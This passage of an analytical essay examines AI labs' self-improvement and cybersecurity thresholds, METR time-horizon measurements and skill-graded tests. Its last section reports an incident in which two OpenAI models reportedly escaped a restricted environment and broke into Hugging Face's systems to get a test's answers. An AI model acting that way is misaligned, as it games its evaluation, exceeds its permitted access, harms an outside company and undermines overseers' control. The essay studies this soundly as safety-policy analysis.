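Suppose the fastest past rate was ninefold a year. A chip shortage would now cut it to threefold, but AI tools keep it at ninefold. Since 9 = 3², the rate is double what it would have been without AI, which satisfies the April comparison. The July version also requires an 81-fold increase, so this case falls well short of it.

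Anthropic defends the change by saying it wants to detect the start of dramatic self-improvement. If AI is only making up for a slowdown elsewhere, the company sees a strong argument that the trend will continue rather than speed up. That is reasonable as long as the slowdown lasts. But if the chip shortage in the example ended, progress could jump with no change in the models. This threshold would have given Anthropic no warning, even though the company would have known that AI was already responsible for half the growth on a logarithmic scale.

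Anthropic has understandably had trouble applying this threshold, since nobody can observe how fast research would have gone without AI. METR estimates the recent acceleration at Anthropic at about twofold, with a range of 1.3 to 3 that extends both below and above the threshold. If normal progress were ninefold a year, that range would correspond to an increase of between 17-fold and 729-fold. On this evidence, it is plausible that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold, as Cotra believes, but also that it hasn't.

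### OpenAI's research intern

In the same September post, OpenAI said it had reached its goal of building an automated research intern, meaning a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028. These research goals are separate from the thresholds in its safety framework.

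The intern label fits in some ways. Like human interns, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks over many steps) work on tasks that someone else has defined, and the company's researchers still set the priorities and decide which results to pursue. OpenAI divides AI research into six phases: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. At the start of the year, the agents mostly wrote code. They then took on much more technical help and monitoring, but high-level planning remained a tiny share of their output.

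In other ways, the agents are nothing like interns. OpenAI's staff find them excellent at fixing problems with the company's internal research systems, whereas an intern would normally ask for help with such problems. Several teams that used to hold office hours for researchers with these problems saw attendance fall in 2026, and one team ended its office hours.

"Can carry out" also describes what the agents sometimes achieve, not what they do reliably. Among successful tasks from the previous six months that would take a person four to eight hours, more than half needed at least one human intervention. A manager might accept that from an intern, but it would be a poor basis for leaving the system to work alone.

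A career stage describes one worker, while a company can run as many copies of a model as its chips allow. In mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. OpenAI defines its High threshold as impact equal to that of a mid-career engineer, so several agents at an intern's level might together reach it. They might also have much less impact, because an hour of an agent's time isn't equivalent to an hour of a person's.

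### Uneven success on research tasks

OpenAI published more detailed figures in November. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), this time subtitled *The jagged frontier*, examines where its agents remain uneven. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the estimated share of tasks that agents completed without human help:

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
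|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The rate doubled for the shorter tasks and nearly tripled for the longer ones. By October, agents succeeded more often on the longer tasks than they had on the shorter ones in March. This is good evidence of broad improvement.

But success varied greatly with the kind of work: it was 79% for monitoring training runs for faults and 25% for writing inference and serving code, the software that runs finished models for users. A company would expect a mid-career research engineer to be competent at both, or to learn the weaker one quickly. Calling the agents "mid-career" would underrate them at monitoring and overrate them at writing this code.

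This matters to the people who delegate the work. Suppose every task takes a person three hours. The person gives it to an agent, spends half an hour checking the result, and does the whole task by hand if the agent has failed.

| Agent's success rate | Average human time per task | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 79% | 1 hour 8 minutes | 2.7 times |
| 46% | 2 hours 7 minutes | 1.4 times |
| 25% | 2 hours 45 minutes | 1.1 times |

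If the agent succeeded less than about 17% of the time, checking its work would take more time than the agent saved. The example understates the agent's usefulness a little, because a person can often fix a failed attempt instead of starting again. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes the agents as failing 75% of complex inference coding tasks, but many of those tasks may have succeeded once someone stepped in.

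The success rates have other weaknesses. In the September post, OpenAI used an AI system to judge whether each task had succeeded, and left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. The rates also depend on which tasks researchers delegate. If researchers keep the work they expect agents to get wrong, the rates overstate the share of all research that agents could do. The rates understate improvement if researchers delegate harder tasks as the agents get better.

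In September 2026, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26% of the company's research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. It based this estimate on ratings by its own models. The figure is a share of all the work, while OpenAI's 46% is a success rate on tasks that researchers chose to delegate, so the two can't be used to compare how much each company has automated.

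The 26% alone is also weak evidence of the overall speed-up. If the work that Claude led had taken no human time, the other 74% would have limited the speed-up to 1 / 0.74, or about 1.35 times. Claude presumably made much of that 74% faster too, and this would count towards the doubling condition even though people were still in charge.

### Speeding up part of the work

The effect of partial automation depends on how much of the work remains at its old speed. If AI makes a share p of the work s times faster, then

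overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s).

If AI speeds up 75% of the work in a 100-day project tenfold, those 75 days become 7.5, while the other 25 stay the same. The project now takes 32.5 days, making it about 3.1 times faster (100 / 32.5). Computer scientists call this relationship Amdahl's law.

If every researcher's job has the same mix, AI has fully replaced none of them. Such a model would not meet Anthropic's old entry-level threshold or the first condition in its current one, even though the company would be doing research three times as fast. A test of whether AI can replace a whole person would not detect this speedup, which is a good reason for Anthropic's second condition and for OpenAI's alternative test based on speed.

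The slow quarter of the work still takes 25 days, but its share of the total rises from 25% to 77% because the whole project now takes 32.5 days instead of 100. OpenAI similarly expects the tasks that are hardest to automate in its own research to take up more of researchers' effort and become the main bottlenecks.

The next table shows how the overall speed-up grows as AI speeds up more of the work tenfold.

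| Share of the work | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|
| 25% | 1.3 times |
| 50% | 1.8 times |
| 75% | 3.1 times |
| 90% | 5.3 times |
| 100% | 10 times |

Going from 25% to 50% adds only about half of the original speed, while going from 90% to 100% nearly doubles the pace. A weakness in one small part of the work can therefore hold back the whole process for a long time, and fixing it can have a large effect.

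### Faster work and faster progress

Anthropic warns that doubling researchers' productivity isn't the same as doubling the rate of progress. Part of the reason is that research also needs computing power. Suppose researchers spend 60 days of a 100-day project working and 40 waiting for experiments to run. If AI makes their work 3.1 times faster, as in the earlier example, the 60 days become 19.5 and the project takes 59.5 days, so progress is only 1.7 times as fast. Even if the human work took no time, the 40 days of waiting would limit the speed-up to 2.5 times.

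The waiting time isn't necessarily fixed. Agents might find bugs before an expensive experiment starts, or design a smaller experiment that answers the same question. Better algorithms would also get more out of each chip. But if progress depends mainly on a few senior researchers' judgement about which large experiments to run, faster programming may just give them more ideas than they have chips to test.

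OpenAI's data don't show how much of this applies. Its researchers ran more experiments per person in August 2026 than at any time since the company began counting in January 2025, but they also had far more computing power. The company thinks agents are meaningfully accelerating its research, but that overall progress probably won't rise as fast as measures such as code written or experiments run. It describes AI research as advancing only when every step goes right, from designing an improvement to catching unsafe behaviour in training.

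Heavy use of agents doesn't prove rapid progress either. In August, the top tenth of OpenAI's research staff by AI use each used more than $7,000 worth a day at customer prices. By November, Udinmwen reported bills of up to $23,000 a day. This spending shows how much the company values the help, but some of it may have gone to failed attempts or experiments that weren't worth running.

### Whether OpenAI's top threshold comes too late

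An essay from May 2026, *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, argues that a model would reach the Critical threshold too late, that nobody can measure the threshold, and that OpenAI judges itself.

The complaint that the threshold comes too late concerns the requirement that progress be five times as fast as in 2024 for "several months". If that means six months, OpenAI would make 30 months' worth of progress at the 2024 pace before it had to halt, which the essay rounds up to about three years. OpenAI's example of fivefold speed is a new generation every four weeks, so six or seven generations could appear in six months. The essay also expects acceleration to continue to ten or twenty times the 2024 pace, and dismisses the alternative test, a superhuman research scientist, as arriving too late to act on.

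Anthropic sets its threshold at twice the normal rate of progress, compared with five times for OpenAI. If normal progress is ninefold a year, twice the rate gives an 81-fold increase in a year and five times the rate gives 9⁵, or about 59,000-fold. The baselines differ, since OpenAI compares progress with 2024 and Anthropic with the fastest rate it has seen without much help from AI, but the thresholds are still very far apart.

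A possible reply, based on OpenAI's account of bottlenecks, is that research will speed up gradually if the tasks that agents do badly hold back the rest. The company would then have time to prepare while progress is two or three times as fast as before. The low success rate on serving code, agents' small role in planning and their frequent need for human help all support this reply for now.

The reply is a better argument for expecting a slow start than for setting a late threshold. If AI does its share of the work ten times faster, research becomes twice as fast when AI covers about 56% of the work and five times as fast when it covers about 89%. At that point, research would become ten times as fast if AI could also do the last 11%. A company that waited until then to halt would be relying on a small set of weaknesses to persist while its models helped to remove them. If it halted when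 research was twice as fast, AI would still be unable to do about 44% of the work.

Limited computing power could instead keep OpenAI from ever meeting the speed test. In the earlier example, waiting for experiments capped progress at 2.5 times the old rate, even with every human task automated. Slower progress would make new abilities less likely to outrun OpenAI's safeguards. But AI would be doing nearly all the research, with few people following it closely. OpenAI would then have to decide whether it had a superhuman research scientist, a term its framework doesn't define further.

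The essay's complaint about measurement is strong. OpenAI gives the step from o1 to o3 as an example of a generational improvement. In the figures Kaplan used, that step added 6.5 points on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index but did not change pretraining loss. OpenAI's loss has fallen seven times faster since early 2026, so by that measure the company might already have passed a fivefold acceleration. But loss barely reflected the 2024 progress that the framework uses as its baseline.

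The essay adds that a fivefold acceleration might be within the margin of error, since Epoch AI's 95% interval for the pace of algorithmic progress in pretraining runs from 4.5 to 14.3 months, a factor of about three. This argument is less convincing because METR's range for acceleration at Anthropic extended only a factor of about 1.5 above and below its central estimate. With an error of that size, a true fivefold acceleration would be easy to tell from normal progress, while a twofold one would be much harder to confirm. A lower threshold gives earlier warning, but a company can dispute for longer whether it has crossed the threshold.

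Outside evaluators would help with such disputes. According to the essay, the GPT-5.5 system card lists outside evaluators for biology, cyberattacks and sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test), but none for self-improvement. METR's work at Anthropic later in 2026 showed that an outside group can fill this role.

The author also objects to an "escape hatch" that lets OpenAI lower its safeguards if a competitor releases a comparable system without similar ones. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI promises to first confirm that the risks have really changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, check that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's. Those conditions make the exception narrower than "escape hatch" suggests, but OpenAI decides whether it has met them.

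The author proposes that an independent body make the judgement and that development halt when models reach a two-month time horizon, meaning that they succeed half the time at tasks that take people two months. The author chose that length because a good researcher might need about two months to write a paper for a leading AI conference, but admits that the exact number is somewhat arbitrary. A figure known in advance would be much harder to reinterpret than "superhuman research scientist". But a single time horizon would average over work as different as monitoring training runs and writing serving code. A company's agents could reach two months while still failing at something its research depends on. The company could also double its pace of research well before then by automating only the tasks its agents do best.

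## Tests graded by human working time and experience

The two-month limit in that essay is a time horizon, a measure that METR introduced in 2025. METR grades each task by how long it takes a person, then works out how long a task a model can complete. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, grades cybersecurity tasks by how much experience a person would need. Both use human time or experience to describe how hard the test is, so a model's result is easy to interpret only if tasks that are harder for people are also harder for models.

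### How METR measures a time horizon

For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) assembled 170 tasks from software engineering, machine learning and related work. One of the shortest, picking out a script from a list of four files, takes people three seconds. A nine-minute task is to fix a bug in the input files for a molecular simulation, and an eight-hour task is to make a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster.

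Professionals with an average of about five years' experience made timed attempts at most of the tasks. Kwa and colleagues discarded the failed attempts and took the geometric mean of the successful times as each task's human time. If three people succeeded in one, two and four hours, the task's human time would be (1 × 2 × 4)^(1/3) = 2 hours. Researchers estimated the times for 21 tasks themselves.

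Each model attempted every task about eight times, and Kwa and colleagues fitted a curve to its results. If t is a task's human time and h is the model's time horizon, then

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the formula gives 50%. The time horizon is therefore the human time of tasks that the model should complete half the time.

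Suppose a model has a time horizon of two hours and a β of 1:

| Human time | Odds of success | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 8 to 1 | 89% |
| 30 minutes | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| 1 hour | 2 to 1 | 67% |
| 2 hours | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 4 hours | 1 to 2 | 33% |
| 8 hours | 1 to 4 | 20% |

The model's odds of success halve each time the human working time doubles, so its 80% horizon is 30 minutes, a quarter of its two-hour 50% horizon. In the 2025 results, 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, so a model that sometimes finished long tasks was unreliable on much shorter ones.

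The curve has the same shape as the Rasch model that Ráczová and colleagues fitted to children's abilities. They estimated each item's difficulty from the children's own results, whereas METR bases difficulty on people's working times. This gives METR's scale a unit that anyone can understand, but it assumes that human time is a good measure of difficulty for a model.

According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a time horizon measures only how difficult the tasks are, though it is easily misread as the length of time a model can work alone. AI agents are usually several times faster than people at tasks they can complete. The people METR timed knew little about the projects beforehand. When Kwa and colleagues gave outside contractors some routine repairs to METR's own software, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. The models'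 results matched the contractors' times better than the staff's.

### How well human time predicts success

Kwa and colleagues found that, across the whole set of tasks, the time humans needed for a task accounted for about 80% of the variation in how often models succeeded at it. Models also tended to succeed at the same tasks, with an average correlation of about 0.73. These results are good evidence that the order of difficulty is similar across models and largely matches the order for humans.

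This result is strong partly because the tasks vary so much in length, from one second to 30 hours. Almost any sensible measure of difficulty would separate recognising a script from a week's programming. The wide age range in Schidelko and colleagues' study of children had a similar effect.

In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's results for 26 models on a larger set of 228 tasks. They estimated from the data the shape of the relationship between human time and difficulty for a model. Difficulty rose in a nearly straight line over most of the range but was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, where a task that takes a person ten times as long is hardly any harder for a model.

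Equal proportional increases in time horizon can therefore represent quite different amounts of progress. Going from 3 minutes to 30 minutes is much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Nguyen and Fithian warn that difficulty could also rise unevenly with length among tasks longer than METR's. A stopping rule set at a time horizon of two months would lie far beyond the range anyone has checked.

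Even when human time predicts an AI's average success rate well, the rate can vary a lot between tasks of the same length. METR gives the example of GPT-5, which had a time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always completed about a third, never completed another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Its success rate averaged roughly 50% across these tasks, but was close to 50% on only a few of them.

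Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across all the models, with 83% of the sets of repeated attempts being all successes or all failures. The figure would be about 60% if a model's chance of success depended only on how long the task takes humans, with luck deciding each attempt. A tester who repeats one two-hour task many times therefore learns a lot about how a model does on that task but much less about how it does on other two-hour tasks.

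### Other kinds of work

Models' time horizons also depend on the kind of work. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the method to other areas, including self-driving and operating a computer. METR found similar exponential growth but very different absolute levels, and expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. A single human working time could not describe a model whose horizon was eight hours in one area and a hundredth of that, under five minutes, in another.

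Time horizon may not make sense at all as a measure in some areas. Nguyen and Fithian cite earlier work by METR on questions about videos, where the time humans needed was only weakly correlated with models' success. They also cite a 2026 study by Mertens and colleagues, which found human time a poor predictor across a broad range of economically relevant tasks. The strong relationship in METR's main results may therefore be specific to software work, and a threshold based on time horizon would be most reliable there.

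Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares time horizons extrapolated from METR's benchmark data with those AI companies' agents achieved on the companies' own work. At 80% reliability, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as those of OpenAI's agents and 41 times as long as those of Google's.

The difference between contractors and maintainers could explain much of this gap. If OpenAI judges its tasks by how long an experienced employee would need, dividing the METR-based horizons by 5 to 18 would make the two comparable and leave a gap of about 2 to 7 times. Some of that may arise because real work is messier, since Kwa and colleagues found that models did worse on messier tasks of the same length. Naam's comparison is a good reason not to apply METR's number directly to a company's research, but it is weaker evidence that the number is wrong for the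 tasks METR used.

### METR's figures in 2026

Kwa and colleagues found that the best models' time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, from 2 seconds for GPT-2 to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3. By February 2026, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours. A month earlier, Cotra had predicted that the best model would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. In March, Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) concluded that this prediction was much too conservative.

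Cotra also advised against taking the 12 hours literally, because the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR had relatively few very long tasks, and more of the human times for those tasks were estimates. An update that METR (2026) published in January had raised the number of tasks of eight hours or longer from 14 to only 31.

How METR analysed the results mattered too. METR (2026) tried several reasonable alternatives in March, including these:

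| Results used for Opus 4.6 | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| All tasks | 12 hours |
| Only tasks that METR keeps private | 7 hours 11 minutes |
| All tasks, counting every one under 15 minutes as a success | 9 hours |

In the last row, a model that never failed a short task has a 50% time horizon three hours shorter than the real Opus 4.6, even though it would be the better model. This happens because the formula has only two adjustable numbers for each model, so a few failures on very easy tasks make the whole curve shallower, and a shallower curve takes longer to fall to 50%. The 80% horizon rose, as expected for a better model, and almost doubled to over two hours.

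This quirk arises because models' abilities are uneven. The formula assumes that a model good enough for ten-hour tasks will almost never fail a one-minute task, but models sometimes do. If a company had to stop development when its model reached a fixed 50% horizon, it could move further below that limit by fixing the model's careless mistakes.

The long-run trend in time horizons is more reliable than any one model's estimated horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in human working times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a consistent error in the human times could make every horizon wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Including people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%.

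The two results are compatible because an error that affects every model equally leaves the growth rate unchanged. If all the human times are twice as long as they should be, horizons of two, four and eight hours are really one, two and four hours, which still double at the same pace. The measurements can therefore still be used to forecast growth, but the error changes when a model crosses a fixed threshold. With a doubling time of seven months, an error of a factor of 2.3 would move that date by more than eight months.

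In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. In November it published a new assessment, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) summarises an MIT Technology Review report on METR's new results. METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some capabilities continued to grow exponentially, but models were weaker at tasks that require judgement. METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

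One likely reason is that computers can automatically check answers to coding and mathematics problems, which makes such problems well suited to reinforcement learning. It is harder to reward a model for choosing a good research direction, because it may take months to learn whether the choice was right. Two tasks could each take a person a week, but a model may get far more relevant training for one of them, a difference that human time alone doesn't capture.

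### Cybersecurity tasks graded by experience

The UK AI Security Institute grades cybersecurity tasks from apprentice to expert level. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025), the institute found that models completed apprentice-level tasks 50% of the time on average, compared with just over 10% in early 2024. In 2025 it also tested the first model to complete an expert-level task, which typically requires more than ten years' experience. The institute estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete, measured by the time humans need for them, was doubling about every eight months.

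In April 2026, the institute reported that Claude Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level tasks that no model could complete before April 2025. It was also the first model to complete a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, which the institute estimated would take a person about 20 hours. The model completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts.

Experience is roughly how long a person takes to learn to do a task, and working time is how long they then need to do it. A specialist with a decade of practice might spot a subtle flaw in 20 minutes, while a beginner could spend a week on simple but laborious checks. The beginner's task would rank as far harder on METR's scale, and the specialist's as far harder on the institute's.

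Grading tasks by human experience can misjudge how hard they are for a model. People need years to become experts partly because they can read only so much and work on one project at a time. A model can learn from an enormous number of manuals and reports of past flaws during training. A task graded as expert-level may therefore be fairly easy for a model if the grade mostly reflects how much a person must have read, but it may still be hard if the grade reflects skilled judgement.

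The December figures offer some support for treating the grades as an ordered scale. Models succeeded at apprentice tasks much more often than at expert ones, and success at each level rose over time. But at least one model could do an expert task when models on average still failed half of the apprentice tasks. That model may have done well at apprentice tasks too, but an "apprentice" score for models in general would still have been a poor basis for ruling out expert-level ability in the best of them.

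The network simulation is a harder test of consistency than separate tasks. If the 32 steps were equally difficult and independent, a model would need about a 96% chance of success at each one to complete the simulation 30% of the time (0.96³² ≈ 0.27). The model could not have finished if it had a serious weakness at any step that it couldn't work around. The result is stronger evidence of broad ability than a high score on isolated expert tasks, but it is weaker evidence about attacks on well-protected companies because the simulation had no defenders trying to stop the model.

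### Mistakes on easy questions

*Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024) is the best-known study of how model errors relate to the difficulty of questions for humans, but it is now mainly of historical interest. It tested older models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families on questions of varying difficulty in five areas, including addition, anagrams, geography and science.

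Questions that people found easy were generally easier for the models too. Larger models trained to follow instructions could answer some hard questions, but the researchers found no level of difficulty low enough for users to trust the models completely. The larger models also gave plausible wrong answers much more often than earlier ones, which had tended to avoid questions they couldn't answer. People checking the answers often missed the errors.

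METR still found occasional failures on very easy tasks in models from early 2026, so the problem was not limited to the older models. However, a standard of no errors would be too strict. METR mentions research suggesting that people fail 0.5% to 1% of their attempts at trivial tasks. Models differ from people here only if they fail more often, or fail where a person wouldn't.

In *When Trivia Is Not Trivial*, Mosolova and Seddah (2026) tested 30 openly available models on 8,640 French quiz questions about 288 topics. The quiz writers had labelled each question as beginner, confirmed or expert. The models' average accuracy was 60% on beginner questions, 52% on confirmed and 48% on expert, so the human labels predicted difficulty for models overall.

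Mosolova and Seddah then asked five French speakers to answer the same questions on the six topics that were easiest for the models and the six that were hardest. On the hardest topics, people's accuracy fell gradually from beginner to expert questions. The models did little better than guessing at every level, and beginner questions were no easier for them than expert ones.

The contrast partly reflects how the researchers chose the topics. Each question has four options, so guessing gives 25%, and a model has no reason to score much below that. If models average 28% on a topic with equal numbers of questions at each level, and score at least 25% at every level, they can't score above 34% at any level. Choosing topics where models averaged close to 25% therefore meant that their scores were bound to be fairly similar across levels. The five people's scores weren't limited in this way, because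 the researchers hadn't selected the topics for low human scores.

In some subjects, models can only guess at beginner questions that people can answer, yet the same models answer specialised questions in other subjects. All 30 models correctly gave the diameter of a golden sphere in the Indian town of Auroville, but only four could identify what is on a pin in the *Hunger Games* stories. A person would probably find the pin question easier, but encyclopedias and educational sources may cover facts like the sphere's diameter more thoroughly.

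The study tested models with 7 billion to 70 billion parameters, much smaller than the leading commercial ones. The models had no internet access in the main tests, and Mosolova and Seddah found in a small experiment that a search tool helped. The exact gaps may not apply to stronger models, but their cause could still apply. How hard a fact is for a model depends on its training data, while a quiz writer's idea of a beginner's question reflects what people pick up from films, songs and the news.

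### When the average is enough

A model can fail some short tasks and complete some longer ones even if its chance of success follows the average trend exactly. For example, suppose the model in the earlier example, with a two-hour time horizon, attempts twenty 15-minute tasks and ten 8-hour tasks. It has an 89% chance of completing each short task and a 20% chance of completing each long one. If the results are independent, it has about a 91% chance of failing at least one short task and an 89% chance of completing at least one long one. The chance of both is about 81%.

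A model that follows METR's curve exactly will probably fail some task that takes a person 15 minutes and complete another that takes a person all day. These exceptions don't disprove the trend, and they don't prove that the model is unlike a person, because a child who fits the Rasch model can also fail an easy item and pass a hard one.

The average trend is enough to forecast when models will probably reach a threshold or to decide when to repeat expensive tests. A rising score on apprentice-level tasks is a good reason to prepare for expert-level ones. A developer who is slightly wrong about individual tasks will usually lose only some time or money.

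Failing a short task rules out a dangerous ability only if the order holds in individual cases. In the example, a model that has failed a 15-minute task still has a 20% chance of completing any particular 8-hour one. METR's strong overall correlation doesn't show that any particular long task requires the skill a short one tests.

A misuse threshold depends on a model's best results. Even a low average success rate can be too high, because an attacker may need only one success. A threshold for replacing a whole research staff might have the same "expert" label, but it depends on the model's worst results, because people may still be needed for a few tasks that the model never completes.

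### OpenAI's cybersecurity thresholds

OpenAI's 2025 framework doesn't use a career stage or a kind of user in its cybersecurity thresholds, although it does for novices in biology and mid-career engineers in AI research. OpenAI describes what a model could do to computer systems instead. Each threshold has two alternative conditions:

| Threshold | First condition | Second condition | Main requirements |
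|---|---|---|---|
| High | Automate whole cyber operations against "reasonably hardened" targets | Automate finding and exploiting flaws that matter in real operations | Strong security, protection against misuse before release, and protection against a misaligned model in large-scale internal use |
| Critical | Find unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-protected critical systems and develop ways to exploit them, without human intervention | Plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets, given only a general goal | Halt development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |

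The worry at the High level is that automation will remove the existing limits on how many attacks people can carry out, so average performance and cost both matter. A model could reach this threshold while failing most of the time, because an operation that succeeded against one target in ten would still produce 100 successes in 1,000 attempts.

The first Critical condition requires a model to find serious flaws in "many" kinds of system. An average score would not show whether a model can do this, because it might find many flaws in one type of software and none in another. The second condition does not require this breadth, so one successful attack could be strong evidence that a model meets it, provided that the attack was new and the target was well protected.

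When a threshold describes an outcome, testers don't have to guess what an expert's skills imply about a model. But they still can't try the model on real critical systems, so they need proxy tests such as those of the UK AI Security Institute. A 73% score on expert-level tasks shows considerable skill, but OpenAI doesn't specify what score would show that a model can attack "hardened" targets rather than "reasonably hardened" ones, or devise new strategies rather than use old ones.

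### The dispute of July 2026

OpenAI disclosed that in July 2026 two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one, left a restricted environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems to get the answers to a cybersecurity test they were taking. The incident provided evidence from outside a test environment. OpenAI had classified GPT-5.6 as High.

Nolan (2026) reports in the Fortune article *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has crossed its own red lines* that several specialists thought the Critical threshold might apply. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI said the unreleased model appeared to meet it. Tyler Johnson, founder of the AI watchdog the Midas Project, took the same view from a plain reading of the text. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said that if the incident didn't count, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold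 worked.

OpenAI didn't answer Fortune's questions about whether the models were Critical. It called the incident unprecedented and said it was conducting a review with outside advisers and would publish a technical report. Johnson acknowledged that the wording was open to dispute, because it was unclear whether the flaws the models had used would satisfy "all severity levels".

The critics' case was weaker under the first condition than under the second. One incident can't establish that a model could find flaws of every severity in many critical systems. But the models apparently chose and carried out an attack on another company with only the goal of doing well on a test, which is close to the second condition. The remaining disagreement is about whether the attack was new enough and the target well enough protected, and the framework doesn't define either standard.

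The models had already carried out the attack, so a low score on an easier, ordinary test could not have shown that they lacked the ability. The incident could still make them look more reliable than they were, since nobody outside OpenAI knew how often similar attempts would succeed. Their success rate matters for estimating how much damage they might do, but the second condition doesn't require them to succeed every time.

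The critics also questioned whether OpenAI had met the requirements of the lower threshold. In February, Johnson's group had accused the company of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model at the High cyber level, without the required protections against misalignment. OpenAI replied that these applied only if a model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. In July, Johnson argued that the models behind the Hugging Face incident clearly had this autonomy, since they had reportedly operated independently for days.

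The framework gives some support to both sides of the February argument. It mentions long-range autonomy in explaining how a model with High cyber skills could escape the company's controls. But it requires safeguards against misalignment for any such model in large-scale internal use, without mentioning autonomy. By July the distinction mattered much less, because the models had shown both abilities together.

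OpenAI placed Astra at the Critical level about five weeks after the Fortune report, but that didn't settle whether GPT-5.6 Sol had already met the definition in July.
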